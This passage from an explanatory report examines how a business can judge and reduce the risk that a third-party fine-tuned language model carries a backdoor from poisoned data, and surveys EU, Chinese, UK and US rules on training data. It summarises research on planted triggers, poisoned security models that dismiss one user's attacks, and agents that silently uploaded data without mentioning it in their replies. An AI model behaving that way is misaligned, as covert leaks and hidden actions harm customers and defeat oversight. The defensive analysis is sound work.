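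Suppose a retailer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues small refunds. The retailer could rent a closed model from a large provider, download an open-weight model from its developer, or download larkfield-support 1.3, a version of that open-weight model fine-tuned by Larkfield, a fictional company.

| | Closed model | Open-weight original | Larkfield's tuned version |
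|---|---|---|---|
| What the retailer can verify | Answers to its own tests; the version name the provider returns | Hashes, and a signature if there is one; the weights; other people's published tests | Hashes; how the weights differ from the original's; parts of Larkfield's data record |
| What it must take on trust | The training data, the weights, and that the version stays the same | The training data, unless the developer publishes it | Larkfield's data and intentions, and everything on trust in the original |
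| What speaks for it | Strong performance; no public file for an outsider to swap | A copy that never changes; many other users who may find faults; freedom to repair it | Better answers to support questions, with no tuning work for the retailer |

The usual argument for a model tuned by a third party is a better score, which is weak evidence of integrity. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that replaces its model with a fine-tuned version because it scored better on a benchmark. They tuned two small open-weight models on synthetic security alerts, including about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were all labelled harmless. Accuracy on ordinary alerts rose from about 18% to 82.7%, and both models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test.

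The poisoned models in the experiment may not have singled out Alice. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that dismissed everything would have scored about as well as they did, and Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts from other users. Either way, a team that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the fault. The retailer should count errors separately for each kind of request and compare Larkfield's model with the original on each kind.

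### How much a clean audit should reassure

Let p be the chance that a model is compromised before an audit, d the share of compromised models that the audit detects, and f its false positive rate. If the model passes, the chance that it is compromised becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Assume that p is 1% and f is 5%. Out of 100,000 such models, 1,000 are compromised and 99,000 are sound. An audit that detects 30% of compromised models passes 700 of them, along with 94,050 sound ones. The chance that a model which passed is compromised is 700 / 94,750, or about 0.74%, only a little lower than the 1% before the audit. An audit that detects 90% passes only 100 compromised models, and the chance falls to about 0.11%.

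When compromised models are rare, most audit failures are false alarms, as with data screens. Here only 5.7% of the models that fail the weaker audit are compromised, and 15.4% of those that fail the stronger one. A failure is a reason to investigate, or to choose another model if switching is easy.

Passing two independent audits that each detect 30% of faults would lower the chance that the model has a fault to about 0.55%. But the second audit adds almost nothing if it has the same blind spot as the first, for example because neither tester thought to vary the date. Published detection rates come from faults that researchers chose to plant, and black-box audits often detected far fewer than 30% of them.

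The starting figure, p, is the weakest number in the calculation. The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only p.

| Chance before the audit | After passing the 30% audit | After passing the 90% check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.74% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 1.2% |

A firm that starts at 10% and whose model passes the strong check ends up more worried than one that starts at 1% and whose model passes the weak audit. Nobody can say which starting figure is right, because few if any attacks have been confirmed and some may have gone unrecognised. The retailer can reasonably guess that Larkfield's version is riskier than the original, since a single publisher can plant a backdoor with few resources, but it can't tell how much riskier.

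The uncertainty about p also affects how much to spend on audits. If a compromised model would cost the retailer $500,000, replacing the 30% audit with the 90% check saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $500,000 = $3,000 on average when p is 1%. It saves $300 when p is 0.1% and $30,000 when p is 10%. The retailer has a much better idea of the possible loss than of p, and it can reduce that loss directly by restricting the model.

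### Going back to an earlier version, or retraining

Returning to an earlier version is the quickest remedy for a fault that arrived with an update. If bad conversations from the contractor Penrow first entered the data for version 1.3, the retailer can restore version 1.2, though it loses whatever 1.3 did better. Comparing hashes confirms only that the old file is back, so the retailer also has to repeat the test that exposed the fault. If the fault came from the open-weight original, every Larkfield version may have it. Customers of a rented service can go back only if the provider still offers the old version.

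Larkfield can also start again from the trusted original and repeat the tuning without the bad examples. Tuning runs of this size can be cheap, but Larkfield has to know which examples to leave out. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), 1% of the training data was bad, and retraining did not remove the effect even when the researchers left out 80% of the bad examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), who worked on image classifiers, explain in *Potion* that the remaining examples put the trigger back into the new model.

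Retraining may work better for small tuning runs on language models, where an attack seems to need a minimum number of examples. In one customer-service experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 planted examples produced a reliable leak and 40 produced none, so finding and removing 80 of the 100 would probably have stopped the leak. Removing 80% would not have been enough against the 520 examples that Yan and colleagues planted in some of their tests, because 104 would have remained, twice the number that made 40% of answers about Joe Biden negative.

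Larkfield can avoid the search by dropping all 3,000 conversations from Penrow, the suspect source. It would lose about a quarter of its data, and the new model would presumably do worse on the questions those conversations covered.

### Defensive tuning

Other methods try to remove a backdoor that nobody has located. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, January 2026) has the developer add its own backdoors during instruction tuning. Kim and Lee put four known triggers into 4% of the examples and paired each with a string of random words. Afterwards, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, which suggests the model had partly merged them. A second round of training, built on 128 clean examples that a person could read, taught the model to answer normally when it saw the known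 triggers, and the attacker's backdoor mostly disappeared as well.

The result depends heavily on how many triggers the developer adds. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, adding four triggers cut the success rate of all four attacks tested to 0.5% or less. With one trigger, one of the attacks still worked 99% of the time. With six, the attacks worked 39–97% of the time, perhaps because the model had learned to react to anything odd in its input. A developer that doesn't know the attacker's trigger couldn't measure these success rates, so it couldn't tell whether it had chosen the right number.

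This method also requires control of the original tuning run, so Larkfield could use it but the retailer couldn't. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for someone who receives a finished model. The recipient trains a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because backdoors with the same purpose shift the model's internal activity in similar directions. The recipient must therefore guess the unknown backdoor's purpose. A dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

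Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spillover in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, but it was uneven. They planted eight backdoors in several models and then trained each model to ignore one trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French. Two backdoors that made the model state a fixed name kept working almost every time unless the training targeted them. All eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind.

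If an auditor has already found the trigger, a more precise repair is possible. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger and take the average difference as a direction b, scaled to length 1. Each layer adds to the model's activity through a table of weights W. Replacing W with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

makes bᵀW′ equal to zero, so the layer can no longer add anything in the direction of the backdoor. But this direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the simple edit raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The full method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions while it makes the edit, and in the same test the rise was about 6 points.

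These are the main results for each method:

| Method | What the defender must have | Attack success, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive triggers (Kim and Lee) | Control of the tuning run, 128 clean examples | 36–96%, then under 4% | Qwen3-8B handled 77–89% of ordinary instructions properly, against 90% after clean tuning |
| Dummy backdoor, Llama (Iwahana and colleagues) | The weights and the type of bad behaviour | 78–93%, then 1–7% | No loss of helpfulness |
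| Dummy backdoor, Mistral (Iwahana and colleagues) | The same | 55–87%, then 0–1% | Helpfulness fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of ten |
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues) | The weights and the trigger | 99%, then 1.7% (Gemma) and 5% (Qwen) | Under 1% of capability; 4 points more harmful answers on Gemma |
| CROW, an earlier tuning method (Kim and colleagues) | The weights | 99%, then 5% (Gemma) and 63% (Qwen) | 14.8% of capability on Gemma |
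| Ordinary clean tuning (Kim and colleagues) | The weights | 99%, then 65–69% | No loss of capability |

The models in the table have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the planted behaviours were crude, such as insulting the user or refusing every request. None of the tests covered a backdoor that quietly leaks customer data. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor to avoid it.

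### Unlearning, and whether the fault is gone

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though chosen examples had never been in its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Someone first has to choose the examples. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, note that most evaluations assume these examples are already known, which is seldom true in practice.

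Knowing which examples are poisoned may not be enough to remove their effects. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing unlearning methods aren't "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *Position* (2026) points out that the methods in that study were given only poisoned examples to forget, and still often left the planted behaviour in place across several attacks and types of model.

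A repair that stops a model's bad output may only have suppressed the underlying behavior. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers shifted an unlearned model's internal activity in a general "undo" direction and recovered more than half of the performance it had lost on the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data also brought forgotten content back, especially when the new sentences had the same structure as the old ones. Both results concern facts rather than backdoors. For backdoors in models that handle images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that after some older repairs, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate.

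These researchers could all measure what remained after repair because they knew what to look for. The retailer can do the same only if it knows the trigger or the bad behaviour. If it applied the dummy-backdoor method as a precaution, its tests would find no backdoor before or after, and it couldn't tell whether the repair had removed a backdoor, missed one or been unnecessary. Repair therefore makes most sense for a known fault in a model that the retailer can't easily replace. If a sound replacement exists, switching to it is usually safer.

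### Limiting the harm from a fault nobody found

Limiting a model's permissions reduces the harm from a fault even if nobody finds it. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the limits, because a backdoor can make a model ignore its instructions. The retailer could let the assistant read only the orders of the customer who is logged in, and send messages only to that customer's registered address. A backdoor that makes the assistant email the conversation to an outsider, like the one Wen and colleagues simulated, would then fail. If the software also caps refunds at $50 each and $1,000 a day, a backdoor that triggers refunds can cost the retailer at most $1,000 before the next day's review.

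Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as closing an account or refunding more than the cap. The person approving should see the action, including the amount and the recipient, rather than the model's description of it, which can omit important details. The SilentCall agents, for example, never mentioned their uploads in their replies. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and 5% need a one-minute approval, staff spend over eight hours a week on approvals. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them closely.

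These limits don't prevent harm caused by the answer itself. An assistant needs no special permission to steer customers towards one brand, give some of them worse advice or wrongly tell a customer that the return period has passed. The limits also wouldn't stop Karlsen and Eilertsen's security model from dismissing malicious alerts, because a dismissal leaves no action for anyone to approve. A team could reread a random 5% of dismissed alerts, but if the model had dismissed ten of Alice's malicious alerts, the team would have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one.

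Slanted advice is even harder to catch by sampling, because a single answer can look reasonable. The retailer can collect many answers on one subject and compare them with answers from another developer's model. For important facts, such as the return period, it can have the software insert approved text instead of letting the model write the answer.

With these limits in place, the retailer could reasonably use either the closed model or the open-weight original for order questions. The original is the better choice if the retailer has the staff to run it, because the retailer can keep a fixed copy, inspect it and go back to it. Using Larkfield's version means trusting one more supplier, which is justified only if that version does clearly better on the retailer's own questions and comes with a usable data record. The retailer should reject any model whose files don't match the maker's hash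 or signature, unless the maker can explain the difference. It should be much stricter if the assistant will give medical or financial advice, because permissions offer little protection there.

### Records, updates and notices

The retailer should record the exact versions and hashes of everything it runs, along with its test prompts and the answers. It should also record the permissions it granted, the doubts it accepted and the name of whoever accepted them. Keeping a copy of the previous version lets the retailer return to it. If the logs show which version produced each reply, the retailer can work out which customers a faulty version served.

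An approval covers only the version and the use that the retailer tested. Different changes call for different checks:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New weights, base model or adapter | Everything, starting with the hashes and the data record |
| Quantised copy or new software for running the model | The new file's hash; replies to the saved prompts |
| Further tuning of a repaired model | The old fault, using its trigger; then the ordinary tests |
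| New tool or wider permissions | Tool calls, and whether the outside limits still hold |
| Report of a fault upstream | Whether the model descends from the faulty model or data; then a test for that fault |

A supplier may change the model without asking, as Fin's maker did when it moved its customers to Apex. The contract should therefore require notice before any change, and the retailer should rerun its saved prompts on a schedule in case the supplier fails to give notice.

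When the retailer finds a fault, it should first switch off the affected function or return to a sound version, and save the evidence. If it uses Larkfield's model, it can run the same test on the open-weight original. If only Larkfield's version fails, the fault probably came from Larkfield's tuning, and Larkfield can search its data and question Penrow. If both fail, the original developer needs to know too. The hub that hosts the files should also be told, since it can warn other users or withdraw the download.

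The report should give the version, the hash, the conditions under which the fault appears and an example that reproduces it, with customers' details removed. The retailer should send the trigger privately, because publishing it would let anyone use the backdoor against services still running the model. The retailer should also tell its own customers if their data leaked or they acted on bad advice. Larkfield has to warn its other business customers, because only Larkfield knows who they are. It shouldn't wait until it has found the cause, because they can restrict the model or switch it off as soon as they know which version is affected.

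## Which checks the law and the standards require, and of whom

A deployer can skip checks it doesn't think are worth the money, unless a law or standard requires them. Most rules on training data require somebody to keep a record, but few require anybody to examine the data itself.

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules. It defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system in their own work. Fin's maker sells a support agent built on somebody else's model, so it is the provider of a system, and a retailer that buys the agent is the deployer. A retailer that downloads a model and builds its own assistant is both provider and deployer.

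The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, as with some medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates now are:

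| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products |
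| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

In December 2026, the AI Act's rules on data quality and poisoning don't yet apply to anyone. They won't apply later to an ordinary support assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds, because it isn't high-risk.

### Data suppliers

The AI Act has no category for a firm that only supplies data, such as an annotation contractor or a dataset seller. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

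The closest rule is Article 25(4), which covers anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. It requires the supplier and the firm that builds the system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*, consolidated text). An annotation contractor such as Penrow arguably supplies a service, but a company that sells a finished dataset could dispute that the rule applies to it, because datasets aren't on the list.

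It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the rule reaches. If Penrow's conversations went into Larkfield's model and another firm built a high-risk system on that model, the builder would need an agreement with Larkfield but might not need one with Penrow, whose work it never received directly. Even where the rule applies, it requires suppliers to help the builder comply, not to check the examples they supply.

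Penrow would probably not be fined for refusing to sign. The European Union added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of offences that carry fines, but the addition covers "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include data suppliers. The builder's best leverage is its freedom to buy from another supplier. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but using them would be voluntary.

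China puts the duty on the developer that uses the data. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services require the developer to write clear labelling rules, train the annotators and check a sample of the labels for accuracy. Britain's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, includes a "data custodian", who is responsible for the data and controls its permissions and integrity. The custodian might be a contractor until it delivers the examples, and the developer afterwards.

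### Base-model developers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives four of them:

- keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, and show it to the authorities on request
- give information about the model to firms that want to build systems on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
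- publish a summary of the training content

The information that developers must give to firms that build systems is the most useful for checking data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer selected and prepared it. The developer owes this information only to these firms, so a retailer that buys a finished assistant has no right to it under Article 53. The developer may also protect trade secrets, which could leave a builder with little more than a description such as "licensed and public data".

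Article 53 doesn't require an independent party to check what a developer reports about its training data against the data itself. The AI Office can ask for the technical documentation, but a developer can comply with the duty to document its data without searching the data for poisoned examples.

Many open-weight developers are exempt from both documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The European Commission argues that such models provide transparency "through their open nature". That argument is reasonable for the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but much weaker for training data, which open-weight developers often leave undocumented. If the base model behind Fin qualifies for the exemption, Fin's maker has no right under Article 53 to learn where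 the model's data came from.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For the largest version of the Swiss model Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. An open model can therefore be large enough for serious commercial use and still be exempt from the documentation duties. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

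Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. The required tests examine the finished model rather than the training data. The secret-loyalty audits showed that such tests can miss planted behaviour when the testers don't know what to look for.

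Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with these duties. Signing it is weaker evidence than meeting a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) because, according to the European Union, these codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of compliance.

The AI Office has stronger powers when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it. It can then inspect premises, examine data, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors. It could use these powers to look at tuning data, but the law doesn't require routine inspections, and the AI Office doesn't supervise systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

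In California, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems since January 2026 to publish a high-level description of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, any cleaning, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The public can read these descriptions, unlike the information that EU developers give only to system builders. But nobody has to check the descriptions against the data, and they can be as general as the EU summaries.

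### China's sampling threshold

The Chinese rules go further than those in the EU and California because they require developers to sample the data. The 2023 measures require providers of generative AI services to the public to use training data and base models from lawful sources. In February 2024 TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document with numerical tests. A developer must sample a source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer must repeat the check after collection.

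The developer also has to assess the whole training collection by having people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. A collection can therefore pass with 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000. The poisoned Alpaca data had 52 planted examples among about 52,000, so a sample of that size would contain about four of them. Even if the readers recognised all four, the data would pass with a score of 99.9%.

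The thresholds are meant to keep out sources with too much material that China prohibits, including political content, and were not designed to catch poisoning. A planted conversation that teaches an assistant to leak addresses can look lawful. A deployer outside China might also object to the result even when the check works, since removing political material can produce the kind of slant that CAISI reported in DeepSeek's models.

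Chinese national standards on the basic security of generative AI services, the security of pretraining and tuning data, and data annotation took effect in November 2025. They are formally recommendations, but a developer has good reason to follow them because the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews AI services offered to the public before launch and can compare them with the standards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contain provisions on AI and extend the law's reach abroad.

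The 2024 document also said that a service built on someone else's base model must use one the authorities had registered. The firm building the service must therefore identify its base model, which Fin's maker has declined to do publicly. Registration shows that the model went through the official review, but not that it is free of backdoors.

### When a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider

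A firm that modifies a general-purpose model may take on the duties of a model provider under Article 53. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

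Suppose that Larkfield fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Larkfield uses 12,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, so it trains on 36 million tokens. Both training runs involve the same number of parameters, so the comparison comes down to tokens. The threshold is

15 trillion / 3 = 5 trillion tokens,

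about 140,000 times what Larkfield used. Larkfield isn't the provider of the model, and the original developer remains responsible for it.

A firm that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power went into training the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For a model of this size without systemic risk, the threshold corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, roughly 2,200 times as many as Larkfield used.

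Few modifications are likely to reach the threshold, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* by the law firm Slaughter and May, though the Commission expects more to do so in future. A company might reach it through long reinforcement training, which can use far more computing power than ordinary instruction tuning. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

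Computing power is a sensible measure for sparing small firms from documenting a model they barely changed, but it has almost nothing to do with whether a firm could have corrupted the model. Larkfield could plant the hundred or so examples needed for a reliable data leak and stay far below the threshold. If its model then went into an ordinary support assistant, the Act wouldn't require Larkfield to document or screen those examples.

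California's AB 2013 has a broader test. It also applies to anyone who materially changes a generative AI system's function or performance, and it explicitly includes fine-tuning. If Larkfield offered its assistant to the public in California, it would probably have to describe its 12,000 examples, however little computing power it had used.

### Firms that build high-risk systems

The AI Act places its main data duties on the provider of a high-risk system. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider also has to manage the data, which includes knowing its origin, controlling how people label and clean it, and looking for biases and gaps. These rules mainly address poor or biased data, but a provider that carefully checked its training examples for errors would have some chance of noticing examples planted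 by an attacker.

The text is unclear on whether these criteria also apply to the data used to train someone else's base model. If they do, a firm that builds on a model with undisclosed data can hardly show that it complies. Otherwise, Larkfield has to examine its own 12 million tokens, but the rule doesn't cover the 15 trillion used to train its base model. The European Union requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 25, and these could settle the question.

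Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. A downloaded base model is a pre-trained component, so a provider that builds a high-risk system on one has some responsibility for its origin. But "where appropriate" gives providers a lot of discretion, and the Act doesn't specify a test. A provider could reasonably argue that checking signatures and searching for triggers was appropriate, even though these methods would miss many backdoors.

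Technical standards should eventually add detail, and the delay in writing them is one reason the European Union postponed the duties. Under the amended Article 42, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the security requirements of Article 15, but only those requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration that doesn't cover poisoning therefore shouldn't be sufficient.

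The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including open-source ones, so that the components don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains that component. The Act is mainly about ordinary software, and it is less clear what due diligence on a file of weights involves. Comparing hashes and checking for reported faults seem to be the minimum.

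Article 25(4) is meant to make suppliers give the provider the help it needs. In April 2026 negotiators agreed to extend these cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. CERRE, writing before the final text appeared, had already read the original article as covering models, and the amended version names them explicitly.

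Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from the written agreement requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. An open-weight developer may therefore be free to withhold its documentation under Article 53 and yet owe a written agreement to any firm that puts its model into a high-risk system. A small European company that downloads a model from a hub may not get a reply from a developer in Beijing or California, let alone a signed agreement. The model's licence is a kind of written agreement, but standard open-source licences don't offer technical access or information about data. If the licence isn't enough, the company may have to choose a model whose developer will sign an agreement.

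### Hosts and deployers

Neither Article 10 nor Article 53 requires a hub such as Hugging Face to examine the training data of the models it stores. A company that runs a model for a high-risk system supplies a service, so it would need a written agreement with the system's provider under Article 25(4). That agreement could usefully cover which version of the model the company runs and how it announces changes, but the company doesn't have to verify how somebody else trained the model.

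Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. These duties could reveal a fault that affects the system in use, but the Act doesn't require deployers to inspect training data they have never received. A deployer of an ordinary support assistant won't even have the monitoring duties.

Official guidance recommends that deployers do more, but it is voluntary. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies in other countries advised organisations to track where their data came from and to verify it with hashes and signatures. They also advised organisations to ask a base model's developer for assurance that its training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Because that assurance covers only known problems, a developer that has never checked its data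 can honestly give it.

The US standards agency, NIST, comes closer to requiring a real check. Its 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends analysing training and tuning data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use. More general security standards, such as NIST's SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, help less, because Sherman's objection to relying on access controls and encryption also applies to them. A retailer whose supplier presents an ISO 27001 certificate should still ask whether anyone screened the tuning data.

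Britain's code of practice divides duties by role. Developers should record where and when they obtained public training data, because people often discover poisoning only after training. They should also publish hashes of the model files they release. "System operators", the code's closest equivalent to deployers, should repeat the evaluations on a model they intend to use and be able to justify choosing a poorly documented one. The standards body ETSI developed the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. Its provisions use the word "shall" but bind only those who claim to meet the standard or have promised to in a contract.

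Public buyers can turn such advice into contract terms. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for basic documentation, such as model, system or data cards. Suppliers must provide it to win the contract, though these cards usually contain little information about individual datasets.

American laws that require or encourage outside scrutiny mostly don't address the integrity of training data. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the auditor compares outcomes for different groups and doesn't need to see the training data. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so a deployer can't use it to demand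 an audit of anyone's data.

### A lightly tuned model in a hospital

Larkfield now sells its tuned 70-billion-parameter model to a hospital as an assistant. Its duties depend on what the assistant is for.

| Purpose | Status under the AI Act | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting appointment letters | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | High-risk because of its purpose | 2 December 2027 |
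| Suggesting diagnoses or treatments | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, as such software usually does | 2 August 2028 |

If the assistant only drafts letters, the AI Act does not require Larkfield or the hospital to check the tuning data. Emergency triage software may also be a medical device, and if it is, its assessment follows the procedure in medical-device law.

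Suppose the assistant suggests treatments and Larkfield first sells it in September 2028. Larkfield is the system's provider because it sells the assistant under its own name, even though it isn't the model's provider. It must ensure that its 12,000 examples meet the criteria of Article 10, take suitable measures against poisoning, and get a written agreement from the base model's developer. Larkfield would be wise to have medical staff read many of the examples, since anyone else would find it hard to spot a wrong dose.

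An outside assessor, called a "notified body", must then assess the assistant before Larkfield can sell it. It examines the documentation and can ask for more tests and, where necessary for its work, get access to the training data. This could provide an independent check of Larkfield's examples. But Larkfield doesn't have the base model's data, so it can't hand it over. If that model is open-source and below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer doesn't have to document the data for Larkfield. Nobody in this chain clearly has to examine the 15 trillion tokens for poisoning.

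The hospital, as deployer, has to use the assistant as instructed and monitor its performance. If it buys the letter-writing version and starts using it to suggest treatments, it becomes the provider under Article 25(1), with all the duties described above, because it has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Larkfield would then have to supply documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system, as a cautious supplier will do in every contract.

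The European Union has told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where sector laws already give equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. The articles the Commission can limit this way include 10, 15 and 25. Medical-device law is one of these sector laws, so Larkfield's duties in 2028 may be narrower than the present text requires.

The date of the first sale also affects which rules apply. If Larkfield had lawfully sold its first copy in July 2028, it could have kept selling the same design to other hospitals without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changed the design. Replacing the base model would presumably count as a significant change, but it is harder to say whether another round of tuning on new examples would. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

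### Duties by role

| Role | Duty | Binding or voluntary | Verification or documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | EU: written agreement with the builder of a high-risk system; probably covers annotation services, less clearly datasets | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Documentation |
| Data custodian | UK code: control access to the data and protect its integrity | Voluntary | Verification |
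| Base-model developer | EU: information on data for system builders (many open-source models exempt) and a public summary | Binding now; older models from August 2027 | Documentation |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | EU: adversarial testing, risk assessment, incident reports, security | Binding now; older models from August 2027 | Verification of the model, not its data |
| Developer of a public AI service in China | Lawful data and base models; checks on samples of labels and sources | Measures binding; standards formally voluntary | Verification, mainly for prohibited content |
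| Developer, or firm that materially fine-tunes a system, in California | Public description of the training data | Binding | Documentation |
| Firm that fine-tunes with over a third of the original computing power | EU: document the changes and the added data | Duty binding; threshold from non-binding guidelines | Documentation |
| Firm that fine-tunes with less | EU: no duties as the model's provider | None, unless it also builds a high-risk system | Neither |
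| Builder of a high-risk system | EU: data quality, measures against poisoning, agreements with suppliers | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Both, but the Act prescribes no test for poisoning |
| Manufacturer of a digital product | EU: due diligence on third-party components | Binding from December 2027 | Verification, with little detail for models |
| Host that runs a model for a high-risk system | EU: written agreement with the system's builder | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Documentation |
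| Deployer of a high-risk system | EU: follow instructions, monitor, report incidents | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Verification of performance, not data |
| Any deployer | US and UK guidance: check provenance and hashes, seek assurances, repeat evaluations | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Both |

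## Who bears the loss, and who ought to do the checking

Few laws require anyone to examine training data, so a poisoned model can harm people even when every firm involved has complied with the law. Liability rules decide who pays for that harm, and a firm that expects to pay for a fault has a reason to look for it.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The main EU rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which covers products that a firm places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December.

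Liability under the Directive doesn't depend on carelessness. Software is a product however the customer gets it, so the Directive covers rented AI systems as well as downloaded ones. The status of tuning data is uncertain. Information isn't a product, and a set of conversations looks like information, but the Directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product. Under that definition, a contractor such as Penrow could be liable as the maker of a component.

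Several firms can be liable for the same product:

- the manufacturer, including for defective components it chose to build in
- a firm that puts its own name on the product and so presents itself as the manufacturer
- the maker of a defective component
- a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it
- the importer or authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU

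A distributor is liable only if it can't name one of these firms in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

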